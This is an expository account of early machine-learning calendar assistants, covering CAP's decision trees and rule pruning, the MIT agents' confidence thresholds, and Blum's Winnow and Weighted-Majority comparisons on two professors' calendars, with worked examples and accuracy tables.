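A decision tree is a series of tests on the features of a situation, where each result leads to another test or to a prediction. CAP built its trees with ID3, a method by Ross Quinlan that adds one test at a time, always choosing the feature that best separates the user's different choices.

Here are ten made-up meetings from the professor's calendar, from which a program is to learn how long her meetings last.

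| Visitor | Came alone? | Time of day | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Yes | Morning | 30 |
| Student | Yes | Afternoon | 30 |
| Student | Yes | Morning | 30 |
| Student | Yes | Afternoon | 30 |
| Student | No | Morning | 60 |
| Student | No | Afternoon | 60 |
| Faculty | Yes | Morning | 30 |
| Faculty | Yes | Afternoon | 60 |
| Faculty | No | Morning | 60 |
| Faculty | No | Afternoon | 60 |

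ID3 measures how mixed a group of meetings is by its *entropy*:

entropy = − sum over the user's choices of (share of the choice × log₂ of that share)

Entropy is measured in bits. A group in which every meeting has the same length has an entropy of 0 bits, and a group split evenly between two lengths has an entropy of 1 bit. The professor's ten meetings include five of half an hour and five of an hour, so they start with an entropy of 1 bit.

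Now split them by whether the visitor came alone. The four meetings with several people all lasted an hour, so their entropy is 0. Of the six with a single visitor, five lasted half an hour and one lasted an hour. Their entropy is:

−(5/6 × log₂ 5/6) − (1/6 × log₂ 1/6) = 0.22 + 0.43 = 0.65

The average entropy of the two groups, weighted by their size, is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.39. The split has reduced the entropy from 1 bit to 0.39, and this reduction of 0.61 bits is its *information gain*. The same calculation gives a gain of 0.12 for the visitor's position and 0.03 for the time of day, so ID3 first tests whether the visitor came alone.

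ID3 then repeats the procedure inside each group. The meetings with several people need no more tests. Among the six meetings with one visitor, position has the largest gain (0.32, against 0.19 for the time of day), because all four students got half an hour. That leaves two faculty visitors, one with half an hour in the morning and one with an hour in the afternoon. ID3 separates them by the time of day, and all the meetings in each group now have the same length.

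The last split is suspicious because it has only one meeting on each side. Information gain also favours features with many possible values. If all ten visitors were different people, splitting by name would produce ten groups of one meeting, each with an entropy of 0. The gain would be the full 1 bit, but the tree would be useless for an eleventh visitor. C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, corrects for this by dividing the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which is high when a feature scatters the meetings into many small groups. Splitting by name has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32, which gives a ratio of 0.30. Splitting by whether the visitor comes alone has an entropy of 0.97 and a ratio of 0.63, so C4.5 chooses this more useful feature.

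### From paths to rules

Joining the tests along a path through the tree produces a rule. The professor's tree has four paths, and one of them gives the rule "if the visitor is alone, is faculty and comes in the afternoon, then 60 minutes". Quinlan published a way to generate rules from trees in 1987, and Mitchell cited it along with the original paper on ID3. Blum compares CAP's method of pruning trees into rules with the one in C4.5.

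Pruning is the remedy for splits like the one on the time of day. The program tries each rule with a condition removed and keeps the shorter version if it does no worse. Suppose the professor's program tests its rules on twenty other meetings:

- Ten students came alone. Nine got half an hour and one got an hour.
- Three faculty members came alone in the morning, and all got an hour.
- Two faculty members came alone in the afternoon. One got an hour and the other half an hour.
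- Five groups came, two of students and three of faculty, and all got an hour.

The rule that predicts an hour for a faculty member visiting alone in the afternoon is right for one of two meetings. Without the "afternoon" condition, it is right for four of five. Without "alone" as well, it also covers the three faculty groups and is right for seven of eight. Removing "faculty", the last condition, would make it predict an hour for everybody, which is right only half the time, so the pruning stops there.

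| Path through the tree | Right on the test meetings | Rule after pruning | Right on the test meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people: 60 | 5 of 5 | Several people: 60 | 5 of 5 |
| Alone, student: 30 | 9 of 10 | Alone, student: 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Alone, faculty, afternoon: 60 | 1 of 2 | Faculty: 60 | 7 of 8 |
| Alone, faculty, morning: 30 | 0 of 3 | Alone: 30 | 10 of 15 |

Pruning can also make rules conflict. In the tree, every meeting follows exactly one path. After pruning, a faculty member who comes alone matches both "faculty: 60" and "alone: 30", so the program needs an order of preference. But the shorter rules cover more meetings. The tree has no branch for an official from a funding agency, because the ten meetings included only students and faculty, while "alone: 30" applies to her if she comes alone.

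If the program uses the same test meetings to choose which conditions to drop and to compute the rule's record, the record will overstate how well the rule works, because the program has chosen the version that happened to do best on those meetings. CAP's nightly update of the records counteracts this by adding meetings that played no part in shaping the rule.

### Ranking the rules and giving advice

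When the user entered a new meeting, CAP found the highest-ranked rule whose conditions all held and put its value into the form as the default. For the lone faculty visitor, the default would be 60 minutes, because the rule that predicts 60 minutes for faculty is right 88% of the time, while the rule that predicts 30 minutes for a lone visitor is right only 67% of the time.

CAP therefore based its advice on the top matching rule alone, even if a dozen lower-ranked rules all disagreed with it. In the MIT agent, by contrast, the five nearest cases could outvote the nearest one. CAP's approach lets the user trace a suggestion to a single rule with a known record, but much depends on ranking the rules correctly.

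Sorting by the plain percentage would rank some new rules too high. A rule that has been right five times out of five would outrank one that has been right 56 times out of 59, though the evidence for it is much weaker. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. The first rule then scores 6/7, or 86%, and the second scores 57/61, or 93%.

The top rule for the start time can also suggest an hour that is already taken, because CAP's features leave out the rest of the professor's day. When this happens, the program can go down its ranked list to the next rule that gives a free hour. A bare decision tree has no such fallback, since it gives only one answer for each meeting.

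### Reading the rules

According to Blum, CAP learned mostly short rules. One rule in the 1994 article by Mitchell and his colleagues has a single condition: if the attendee is a graduate student, the meeting is in room Weh5309, presumably room 5309 in Wean Hall on the Carnegie Mellon campus. The rule was right 56 times out of 59.

A professor or secretary can quickly see that such a rule fits how students visit, without knowing anything about entropy. From the rule's record, they can expect to correct the room about one time in twenty. If the professor is moving to another office in August, they can also tell that the rule will be out of date then, before CAP has recorded any mistakes.

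Blum's own program, which learned from the same calendars by a different method, produced rules of two conditions each. Here are three that it weighted heavily for the length of Mitchell's meetings:

- A single visitor from the ECE department (presumably electrical and computer engineering) gets 30 minutes.
- Two or more research programmers get 60 minutes.
- Faculty members from outside Carnegie Mellon get 60 minutes.

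The rule for outside faculty makes sense, because someone who has travelled to see you will expect more than half an hour. Mitchell would probably not have mentioned the ECE rule if an engineer had asked him about his habits. The rule describes a pattern in his behavior, and it may reflect something the features leave out, such as a few people from that department who came regularly about small matters.

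Blum warns that the weights in his program are not success rates, because the program raises a rule's weight only when the rule was right and the program's overall prediction was wrong. CAP's ranking is easier to interpret because it depends on each rule's own performance.

### Why Mitchell's group chose trees

The obvious alternative was a neural network, a program that makes predictions by passing numbers through layers of weighted connections and learns by adjusting the weights after errors. Mitchell's group seriously considered it. His 1991 paper cites the work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams that had made the method popular, and the first version of CAP had competing learners. Blum reports that the group also tried other kinds of decision tree, and that none of the alternatives did better than the chosen method.

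Accuracy was about equal, so the group could choose on other grounds, and two of these favoured trees. One was that people can read rules. A secretary who wants to know why the program keeps suggesting the wrong room can't find out from a network's weights.

The other was that rules are separable. Each has its own conditions and its own record, so CAP could keep a good rule from last month, add one from last night, and move a bad one down the list without changing the rest. In a network, every prediction depends on many weights together, so the part that has learned about graduate students can't be moved from an old network to a new one. CAP rebuilt its trees every night from recent meetings. If it had used networks instead, it would have had to choose between the old one and the new one, or run both.

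In Mitchell's early experiments, the learned rules performed about as well as hand-written ones for the meeting attributes he had tested.

### What a day's delay costs

CAP learned at night, so if the secretary booked four seminar speakers into a new room on Monday morning, it could not use the first booking to help with the other three. Because people often do calendar work in batches like this, the most useful example may be one from a few minutes earlier.

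Blum's own program normally learned after every meeting, but to measure the effect of waiting, he also ran a version that updated only at the end of the day. Averaged over the four fields, accuracy fell from 63% to 59% on User A's calendar and from 62% to 56% on User B's. With the larger set of 34 features, the delay lowered accuracy by 3 points for User A and 12 for User B.

These losses don't apply directly to CAP. Blum's program could change a prediction after a handful of mistakes, so a delay of a few hours withheld examples it would have used. The first of Monday's four bookings would barely change a tree built from 120 meetings, even if CAP could regrow it immediately. To benefit from faster updates, Mitchell's group would have needed a method that also gave more weight to the latest examples.

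Blum's program made all 1,685 predictions for User A, learning as it went, in about 30 seconds on a SPARC10, a workstation of the period. It took about a sixtieth of a second per meeting, so it did not need to do its learning overnight.

### Choosing the features automatically

A calendar entry has many features, and ID3 does not ignore the useless ones when given all of them. Each test divides the meetings into smaller groups, and in a small group a useless feature can seem to predict the outcome perfectly by chance.

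In a group of six meetings, three of half an hour and three of an hour, a yes-or-no feature unrelated to length has a one in 32 chance of separating the two lengths perfectly, if "yes" and "no" are equally likely for each meeting. With 12 such features, the chance that at least one does so is 32%. With 34, it is 66%. ID3 can't distinguish such a feature from a useful one, because both have the maximum information gain. Pruning removes some of the resulting conditions, but by then the tree has already split the group on the wrong feature and may never have tested the useful one.

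In *Greedy attribute selection*, Caruana and Freitag (1994) studied the problem on two calendar prediction tasks. They found that the decision-tree programs ID3 and C4.5 did poorly on new meetings when given every available feature. To fix this, they searched for a smaller set of features with which the tree-growing program did well.

Trying every set is impractical, because 34 features form about 17 billion sets and the program has to grow and test a tree for each one. Caruana and Freitag instead used *greedy hillclimbing*, which changes the set one step at a time and always takes the step that helps most. In its simplest form, the search starts with no features. It grows a tree with each feature on its own and keeps the best feature, then tries adding each of the others, and continues until no addition improves the predictions. With 34 features this takes at most 34 + 33 + ... + 1 = 595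 trials. The search can also start with all the features and remove them one by one.

Starting with no features and starting with all of them can give different results. Suppose the professor gives students half an hour in the morning and an hour in the afternoon, and does the reverse with faculty. Neither position nor time of day alone helps predict a meeting's length, so a search that starts with no features may never add either. A search that starts with all the features keeps both, because removing either one makes its predictions worse. But it has to begin by growing trees with all the features, which ID3 handles badly.

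Caruana and Freitag compared five greedy search procedures and concluded that such searches can improve predictions substantially. They also worked on caching, or storing results for reuse, because successive trials differ by only one feature and the program would otherwise often grow the same tree twice.

Chance can still affect the selection. A program that compares hundreds of feature sets on the same few dozen test meetings will find some that do well by luck, just as ID3 finds features that look useful by luck in small groups. A fair test of the chosen set uses meetings that played no part in choosing it.

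The search also finds the features that suit ID3, which are not necessarily all those that are informative about the user. Blum's program did as well or slightly better when he gave it all 34 features instead of CAP's smaller sets. He suggested that features of little use to ID3 could help a method that combines the predictions of many small rules.

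## Measuring how often the agents were right

Both groups scored their agents by comparing each prediction with the user's decision. The MIT group used simulated users, and the Carnegie Mellon group used two professors' real calendars.

### Seven simulated users at MIT

Kozierok and Maes invented a research group of eight people so they could try out several months of scheduling in a short time. The group had a professor, her director, three graduate students and three undergraduates. The results cover only seven agents, and Kozierok and Maes do not explain which member had no agent.

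The researchers gave each person a timetable, mostly of classes and regular outside meetings, and a preference for certain kinds of hours. They also decided who had reason to meet whom, and about how often. Using this information, they wrote a series of meeting requests and chose replies that fit each invited person's characteristics. They then recorded the agents' predictions as the agents went through the requests and replies.

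For each agent, Kozierok and Maes plotted the confidence of its predictions in order and marked whether each was right. The longest graphs run to about 50 predictions. They left out the first five predictions, which they called essentially random. This fits the method, because the agent uses the five nearest cases and does not have five until its sixth prediction.

The agents made wrong predictions much less often as the simulated months went by. Their confidence in correct predictions rose, while it stayed low for wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok wrote that all seven agents learned to make mostly correct predictions.

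Neither paper gives a percentage for "mostly" or includes a baseline. The papers also do not report how often each user accepted or declined meetings, so a program that always suggested "accept" might have done as well.

Some of the rise in confidence would have happened even if the predictions had not improved, because the factor N/5 in the confidence formula lowers the result less as the memory fills up. The gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions is better evidence of improvement, because that factor applies to both.

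Some users were harder to learn than others. Agents 1 and 2 had the users with the most complex and idiosyncratic habits, and Agent 3 had the simplest. Agents 4 to 6 had users with fairly complex but well-defined habits, and improved fairly steadily. Agent 7's user also had unusual preferences, but disliked weekly meetings, which made the agent's job easier. The user had to answer a new, very similar invitation for each meeting instead of one for a whole series, so the agent got many examples of the same decision.

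Kozierok and Maes planned to show users graphs like these to help them decide when to trust the agent. On Agent 1's graph, they drew possible settings for the two confidence thresholds, "tell-me" and "do-it". It is easy to choose good thresholds when all the predictions are already plotted, but a user has to choose them before the next invitations arrive. The papers don't test thresholds on later predictions.

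The agents also had to find a time within a one-week range for a meeting of the whole group, about a third of the way through the experiment and again about two thirds through. The first meeting time was convenient for everybody. The second was less convenient for two people, who could still accept it. The researchers checked that week by hand and found no time that would have suited all the participants better.

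That check rules out a time that everybody would have preferred, but another time might have suited those two much better and been only slightly worse for somebody else. Two trials are also very few. The agents only considered times when people were free, so to judge how much the learned preferences contributed, one would need to know how a random choice among those times would have turned out.

### What the invented users left out

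The simulated users were consistent because the researchers picked every reply to match a fixed description of the person. Real people accept a meeting one week and refuse a nearly identical one the next, because they are tired or have a deadline that isn't in the calendar. The researchers also wrote both the characters and the features, so if they gave a student a dislike of morning meetings, they were likely to include a feature for the time of day. The agent would then have most of the information that produced the reply.

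Kozierok and Maes based most of the characters on actual people, but they made up a few because several people in the one group they looked at had very similar preferences and they wanted more variety. This was a reasonable way to test the program on varied users, but it means we can't learn from the experiment how varied real users are. That matters because their argument for learning agents required users to differ greatly from one another.

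They also describe no change in anybody's habits during the simulated months, although they expected such changes to be common at universities.

Maes and Kozierok recognised that the simulation was easier than real life. They expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the agents down, but trusted the learning method to handle them, since it does not require similar cases to have the same outcome. They planned to observe and interview the colleagues who were trying out the agent, but neither paper gives results from those trials. The two papers therefore support only the conclusion that the method can pick up fairly complicated habits from a few dozen examples, if the habits are regular and the features describe them.

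### CAP against hand-written rules

In 1991, in Carnegie Mellon's earliest comparison, Mitchell's learned rules roughly matched hand-written ones. By 1992 the group had more results, which Kozierok and Maes summarised as showing that learning programs often did better than hand-coded ones.

Mitchell argued for learning apprentices because they cost less than hand-written rules, so matching the rules' accuracy would have been enough for him. But the comparison depends on how much work the engineer put into the rules, since a set written for a professor's calendar in an afternoon will be worse than one written over a month. Beating the default value is less impressive, but anyone can compute the default in the same way.

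### Two professors' calendars

Mitchell and his colleagues used that baseline in their 1994 article, which covers both faculty users and all four fields that CAP predicted. The learned rules were right 47% of the time on average, against 24% for the default value. The best result was 69%, for the length of User B's meetings, and the worst was 31%, for their start times.

Blum later published CAP's score for every field. His figures agree closely with those in the 1994 article, though he gives 32% for User B's start times.

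| Field | User A (1,685 meetings) | User B (554 meetings) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 64% | 33% |
| Duration | 63% | 69% |
| Start time | 34% | 32% |
| Day of the week | 50% | 37% |
| Average | 53% | 43% |

The overall average of 47% weights the two users equally. User A had three times as many meetings, so the share of all CAP's predictions that were right is slightly higher, about 50%.

Learned predictions were roughly twice as accurate as the default value, and a gain of 23 points is far too large to be chance with this many meetings. But the default is a weak baseline because it ignores who is coming and what the meeting is for. A stronger baseline would be the value from the last meeting with the same person, which a secretary would get by copying an old entry.

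Most of the difference between the two users comes from location. Without it, User A averages 49% and User B 46%. Other learning methods later did much better on the same bookings, so User B's low score for location is probably due more to CAP's method than to User B meeting people in many different places. User B's record was also short. CAP learned from the latest 180 meetings, and nearly a third of User B's 554 meetings had passed before it had that many.

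On average, CAP would have filled in 2.1 of the four fields correctly for User A and 1.7 for User B. It would have gotten all four right for at most 34% of User A's meetings and 32% of User B's, which are its scores on the hardest field. If mistakes in the four fields were independent, the shares with all four right would be only 7% and 3%. The true figures are probably somewhere in between, because an unusual meeting is often unusual in several ways at once.

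### Accuracy against coverage

These scores count nearly every meeting, including those for which CAP had only a poor rule. An agent can also make no prediction when it is unlikely to be right. Its performance then has two measures: accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right, and *coverage*, the share of all cases in which it makes a prediction. Multiplying them gives the share of all cases that the agent gets right. An agent that predicts only when it is nearly certain can be very accurate but make too few predictions to be of much use.

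CAP could make this trade because every rule had a track record. Mitchell's group illustrated the trade with the locations of User A's meetings, using the 60 meetings that followed the ones CAP had learned from. The best rule alone covered 33% of them and was right 95% of the time, or about 19 out of 20. All 52 rules together covered nearly all 60 meetings and were right 67% of the time, or about 40 out of 60. The other 51 rules therefore covered about 40 meetings and got about 21 right, a little over half.

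With 20 meetings, one more mistake would have brought the best rule down to 90%. When an agent chooses which cases to predict, its accuracy should also be compared with the default value's accuracy on the same cases, so 95% on the chosen meetings can't fairly be compared with 24% on all of them. Suppose the professor sees a third of her visitors in her own office, which is also the room she uses most. The default value would suggest the office for those visitors too, and would be right as often as a rule that covered only them. The rule would still be useful, because it identifies the meetings for which the suggestion is safe.

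The group also varied the record that a rule needed before CAP would use it. For User A, averaged over the four fields, a stricter requirement raised accuracy from 52% to 79%, while coverage fell from 99% to 32%. For every 100 fields that a secretary has to fill in, this works out roughly as follows:

| | Using nearly every rule | Using only rules with a strong record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 51 | 25 |
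| Wrong suggestions | 48 | 7 |
| Left blank | 1 | 68 |

The stricter setting removes 41 wrong suggestions and also 26 correct ones. The suggestions it removes were right 39% of the time.

CAP's rule records served the same purpose as the MIT agent's confidence levels, and Mitchell's group published percentages for how well the records worked. The MIT graphs contain the same kind of information, but a reader would have to count the points above each confidence level to extract it.

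### How far to trust CAP's scores

Mitchell's group obtained the 1994 figures, including CAP's 47% accuracy, by replaying the stored meetings through a better learner than the one that had made suggestions to users. A replay lets researchers compare methods on the same meetings, but it measures the advice CAP could have given, which was probably better than the advice users saw.

The stored decisions may also be biased towards CAP's own suggestions, because a default that the secretary left unchanged counted as the user's choice, and a later learner that predicted it was scored as correct. The score would have been lower if the secretary had started from a blank form, though nobody measured by how much.

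The design of the program has a similar problem. If the group chose the window of 180 meetings and decision trees by looking at the same two calendars, the scores will be slightly too high, and only testing the program on a new user's calendar would show by how much. All the evidence comes from two professors, one of whom led the project.

Exact matching, by contrast, lowers the scores, because it gives no credit for a near miss or for a room that would have suited the user equally well. The effect is largest for start times, which have the most possible values and very low scores for both users. Exact matching is still a good way to compare two methods, because the same strict standard applies to both, but it is a poor measure of how useful an agent is to its user.

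The averages hide changes over time as well, such as the dips in accuracy that Blum saw around the ends of semesters.

### Good enough for advice

Whether 47% is good depends on what happens to the other 53%. Suppose it takes the secretary five seconds to fill in a blank field, one second to approve a correct default, and six seconds to notice and replace a wrong one. If the agent's accuracy is p, a field with a default takes

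p × 1 + (1 − p) × 6 = 6 − 5p seconds

on average. This is less than five seconds whenever p is above 20%. Every one of CAP's eight scores is above that, including the 32% for User B's start times. With these made-up costs, the strict setting would even be a mistake. The suggestions it removes are right 39% of the time, so showing them would save the secretary about a second each.

If the program instead books the meeting without asking, each field it handles saves five seconds, but a wrong room may send a visitor to the other end of the campus and waste ten minutes. The agent has to be right 99.2% of the time to save as much time as it wastes. User A's best location rule, which was right 95% of the time, would save 500 seconds over 100 meetings and waste 3,000.

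Mitchell and his colleagues also considered CAP's rules accurate enough for it to advise a user who could overrule it, but not for it to schedule meetings on its own.

The MIT design allowed more autonomy, with some protection against mistakes. Kozierok and Maes suggested that a user might let the agent act alone only when its confidence was above the higher threshold and the meeting was at least a certain time away. The agent could then report what it had done. For a meeting three weeks off, the user has time to read the report and undo a wrong reply, although a colleague may have received it by then. Nobody had shown, with a real user's invitations, how high the threshold would have to be.

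In 1995 a builder of agents, very probably Maes, said that agents would always make mistakes, according to a collection of remarks at Elon University. The speaker thought this acceptable because people who delegate to a human assistant also give up some accuracy, and delegation was the only way to cope with the amount of work. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfect agent. But on CAP's figures, a professor would have been delegating to an agent that got the start time wrong two times out of three, and a human assistant with that record would not be left to book meetings alone.

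## Trying other learning methods on the same calendars

We can't tell from CAP's scores alone whether its mistakes came from the professors' irregular habits or from the way it learned. One way to find out is to run a different method on the same meetings, and Blum tried two. Both came from theoretical work on machine learning, and his main aim was to show that they were also useful in practice. Each program went through the meetings in chronological order, predicting each one before learning from it. *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Based Algorithms*, an earlier conference paper on the same experiments, called the calendars "a large dataset", though 2,239 meetings would not be considered large today.

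### An expert for each pair of features

The simpler method, Weighted-Majority, combines the predictions of many small predictors called *experts*. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had analysed it mathematically. Blum thought the right two features might be enough to predict a field well, so he created an expert for every possible pair. This gave 66 experts for location, which had 12 features, and 120 for day of the week, which had 16.

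Each expert works like a lookup table. For a meeting with one student, the expert for position and number of visitors looks up the last five such meetings and predicts their most common length. If there have been none, it predicts the most common meeting length in the whole calendar.

Every expert starts with a weight of 1. For each meeting length, the program adds up the weights of the experts that predict it, then suggests the length with the highest total. After the user chooses a length, the program halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. An expert that has made ten more mistakes than another therefore has about a thousandth of the other's weight. Blum found that the exact penalty made little difference.

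The weights show which pair of features is most useful. For the location of User A's meetings, it was the number of people and the type of seminar. Blum also tried experts that used three features. For location, the best three were the best pair plus one more feature, but for duration, the best three shared no feature with the best pair. This can be a problem for searches that add one feature at a time, such as those of Caruana and Freitag, because they could not get from the best pair for duration to the best three by adding features.

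### A specialist for each pair of values

Blum's other method was a new variant of Winnow, an algorithm that Littlestone published in 1988. Each small predictor covers a pair of feature *values*, such as "the visitor is a student" and "the visitor is alone". Blum called these predictors *specialists* because each votes only when both of its conditions hold. It votes for the most common outcome of the last five times they held. The first time they hold, it does not vote because it has no earlier outcomes to use.

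Suppose the professor's program uses three features: the visitor's position, the visitor's department, and whether the visitor comes alone. When a computer science student asks to see her alone, three specialists vote on the length of the meeting.

| Specialist's conditions | Last five lengths | Vote | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, alone | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 1 | 1.5 |
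| Student, computer science | 30, 60, 60, 30, 60 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Alone, computer science | 30, 60, 60, 30, 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An hour gets 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 and half an hour gets 1, so the program suggests an hour. The professor books half an hour. Because its suggestion was wrong, the program multiplies the weight of the specialist that was right by 3/2 and halves the weights of the other two. Each specialist also adds the new meeting to its memory and drops the oldest of its five.

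The next time a computer science student comes alone, the three specialists vote as before, because half an hour is still in the minority in two of the memories. But now half an hour wins 1.5 to 0.625. If the professor books half an hour, the program keeps the correct specialist's weight at 1.5 and halves the other two again. The original Winnow changes weights only after a wrong overall prediction. Blum added the extra halving because it improved accuracy slightly.

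Accuracy dropped significantly when Blum raised a specialist's weight every time it was right. A weekly seminar shows why this could do harm. Dozens of specialists would recognise the seminar and predict it correctly every week, so their weights would keep growing even though the program already got it right. Some of them would also vote on other meetings, where their inflated weights could outweigh a specialist with better information.

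Winnow can make finer distinctions than Weighted-Majority. Weighted-Majority gives the expert for position and number of visitors a single weight, which applies to both students and faculty even if the professor's habits are regular only with students. Winnow has a specialist for each case, with its own weight.

### Scores on the two calendars

The table gives CAP's scores beside those of Blum's two programs, which used the same selected features. The last column is for a version of Winnow that learned only at the end of each day.

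| User and field | CAP | Weighted-Majority | Winnow | Winnow, learning daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A: location | 64% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| User A: duration | 63% | 64% | 71% | 68% |
| User A: start time | 34% | 39% | 51% | 45% |
| User A: day of the week | 50% | 56% | 57% | 53% |
| **User A: average** | **53%** | **57%** | **63%** | **59%** |
| User B: location | 33% | 67% | 71% | 62% |
| User B: duration | 69% | 69% | 73% | 70% |
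| User B: start time | 32% | 52% | 58% | 49% |
| User B: day of the week | 37% | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| **User B: average** | **43%** | **58%** | **62%** | **56%** |

Winnow beat CAP on all eight fields, by an average of 10 percentage points for User A and 19 for User B. The largest gain was on User B's locations, where accuracy rose from 33% to 71%, or about 210 more correct rooms in 554 meetings. An agent could therefore make more accurate predictions from these records than CAP did with its average of 47%.

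The gains vary a lot between fields. Winnow gained only 4 points on the length of User B's meetings, about twice the 2.1 points that Blum gives as the typical effect of chance on a calendar of that size. Its predictions of start times improved much more for both users, though about half of them were still wrong.

Weighted-Majority did notably well, doubling CAP's score on User B's locations by doing little more than finding a good pair of features and predicting what had happened the last few times. Using three features per expert instead of two raised its average by 3 points for User A and 2 for User B. Blum says that Winnow hardly improved with three conditions per specialist instead of two, and did much worse with one.

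### How much of the gain comes from learning sooner

Blum acknowledged that the comparison was in some sense unfair to CAP, which learned only at night. The version of Winnow that learned at the end of each day is a fairer test, and its average was still 6 points above CAP's for User A and 13 above for User B. Those leads were about 60% of the original gain for User A and about two thirds for User B.

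Most of the remaining advantage for User B came from location and start time, where the daily version was 29 and 17 points better than CAP. It was only 5 points better on the day of the week and 1 point better on duration, and the 1-point difference could easily be chance. For User A, the daily version was 11 points better on start time and between 3 and 6 points better on the other fields.

The daily version shows which method makes better use of the same day-old information. A secretary would care about the higher scores, since Blum's programs were fast enough to learn between bookings.

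Neither comparison removes the bias from adjusting a program on the meetings used to test it. Blum reports trying several variations on the two calendars, such as one, two or three conditions per specialist and different ways of changing the weights. But the same bias probably affects CAP's scores, and several of Blum's variations made no noticeable difference, so the bias seems unlikely to explain gaps of 6 and 13 points.

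### Switching off the weights

Blum's Winnow learns in two ways. Each specialist stores recent outcomes, and the program learns how much weight to give each specialist. To separate the effects of the two, Blum ran the program with every weight fixed at 1, so the specialists still learned what to predict but all counted equally.

| Average accuracy | User A, weights learned | User A, weights fixed | User B, weights learned | User B, weights fixed |
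|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning after every meeting | 63% | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Learning daily | 59% | 44% | 56% | 32% |

When the program learned after every meeting, holding the weights fixed lowered its accuracy by 11 points for User A and 6 for User B. It still about equalled CAP's 53% for User A and easily beat CAP's 43% for User B. But when the program could learn only at the end of the day, holding the weights fixed lowered its accuracy by 15 and 24 points, leaving it well below CAP for both users. The program's gain over CAP in the fair comparison, where it learns only at the end of the day, therefore depends on adjusting the weights.

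The largest fall was for User B's locations. With fixed weights, the program was right 65% of the time when it learned after every meeting and 29% when it learned daily. With learned weights, accuracy fell only from 71% to 62%. Blum doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that people often book similar meetings in one sitting. A program that has just learned from one of them can get the next one right without knowing which features matter, because many of its specialists have stored the same recent room. A program that doesn't learn until the evening lacks that information, so it has to know which specialists to rely on.

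If that is right, some of the accuracy in the columns for immediate learning comes from repeating what the user has just typed. This still saves a secretary from retyping it, but it is weaker evidence of how well the program knows the user's habits.

### Adding the features that CAP left out

Blum then gave both programs the set of 34 features, without the feature search that CAP's decision trees relied on. Winnow's average rose from 63% to 65% for User A and from 62% to 63% for User B, and its accuracy did not fall on any field. Weighted-Majority's average rose from 57% to 63% for User A, mostly because of gains on start times (39% to 50%) and durations (64% to 73%), and stayed at 58% for User B.

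These results fit the mathematics. Blum proved a limit on the number of mistakes his Winnow can make when a user's habits consist of *r* rules of two conditions each. It assumes that the rules are never wrong and that at least one of them applies to every meeting:

mistakes ≤ 2r × log₁.₅(3n)

Here n is the number of specialists that vote on a meeting, which is at most the number of pairs of features. With 12 features, n is at most 66, and the limit is about 26 mistakes per rule. With 34 features, n is at most 561, and the limit is about 37. The maximum number of votes grows more than eightfold, but the limit rises by only about 40%. Irrelevant specialists soon lose influence because each mistake halves their weight.

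No real calendar meets these assumptions, since a professor sometimes gives a student an hour for no reason the program can observe. Blum points out that the method tolerates some exceptions to the rules. Each exception halves the weight of a good specialist, so the program may make a few more mistakes before the weight recovers.

The extra features helped less when the program learned only at the end of each day. With 34 features, the daily version averaged 62% for User A, 3 points better than with CAP's features, and 51% for User B, 5 points worse. User B's calendar has only a third as many meetings, so the program had fewer examples to learn which of its many specialists were good. The daily version beat CAP by 6 to 9 points for User A and 8 to 13 for User B, depending on the features.

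Using more features also takes more time. Winnow took about 90 seconds to go through User A's calendar with 34 features, compared with about 30 seconds with the smaller set. By the end it had created 59,731 specialists, but only 561 could vote on any one meeting. The program could find those without checking the rest.

Weighted-Majority can save time by discarding experts that do badly. Blum tested this on predicting the day of User A's meetings, with 34 features and 561 experts. Dropping experts whose weight fell below a hundred-thousandth of the highest left accuracy unchanged at 55.8%, but a cutoff of a thousandth lowered it to 51.8%. Since each mistake halves an expert's weight, the stricter cutoff discards an expert about ten mistakes behind the best, while the looser one waits until it is about seventeen behind. An expert that is ten mistakes behind in the first few months can still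 turn out to be one of the best.

### Making fewer predictions

Winnow, like CAP, can leave a field blank when its confidence is low. Blum's version split each specialist's vote among the outcomes in that specialist's memory, and made a prediction only if the leading outcome got a large enough share of the total vote.

In the professor's first meeting above, the specialist for a student alone gives its whole weight of 1 to half an hour. The specialist for computer science students has a record of three one-hour meetings and two half-hour meetings, so it gives 0.45 to an hour and 0.30 to half an hour. The third specialist gives 0.30 to an hour and 0.20 to half an hour. Half an hour now has 1.5 out of 2.25, or 67% of the vote. The program would suggest it with a cutoff of 60%, but would leave the field blank with a cutoff of 70%.

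In this example, splitting the votes would also have corrected the wrong suggestion, because the one specialist with a consistent record counts for more. On the real calendars, however, Blum found that splitting made no significant difference to accuracy when the program made a prediction for every meeting, but it did help the program decide which predictions to hold back.

Blum compared the methods on predicting the length of User A's meetings. When Winnow made predictions for half of the meetings, it was right 86% of the time. CAP was right about 70% of the time at the same coverage and never got above 74% at any coverage. For every 100 meetings, Winnow would make about 43 correct suggestions and 7 wrong ones, and CAP about 35 correct and 15 wrong. Winnow therefore makes about half as many mistakes, a larger improvement than its 8-point lead when it predicts every length. Blum ran the delayed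 version only for the accuracy scores, so Winnow's lead here probably comes partly from learning after every meeting.

A stricter cutoff did not always improve accuracy. For the day of User A's meetings, accuracy fell somewhat at very high cutoffs, and Blum could not say why. One possible cause is a regular meeting that has just moved, since all the specialists that recognise it would still predict the old day.

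Mitchell's group also tried Winnow. Blum cites a 1995 paper by Armstrong, Freitag, Joachims and Mitchell about WebWatcher, a learning apprentice for the World Wide Web. The paper reported a similarly good trade-off between accuracy and coverage when WebWatcher used Winnow to predict links.

### Later studies of the same data

Other researchers used the calendars to test methods for data that change over time. Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, used the 1,685 meetings of User A. Their program is similar to Weighted-Majority, but its experts are complete learning programs. It also adds an expert when its overall prediction is wrong and deletes experts whose weights fall too low.

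For the calendars, each expert was a *naive Bayes* learner. It counts how often each outcome occurs and how often each feature value occurs with it, then predicts the outcome that these counts make most probable. It is called naive because it assumes that, for a given outcome, the features are unrelated to one another.

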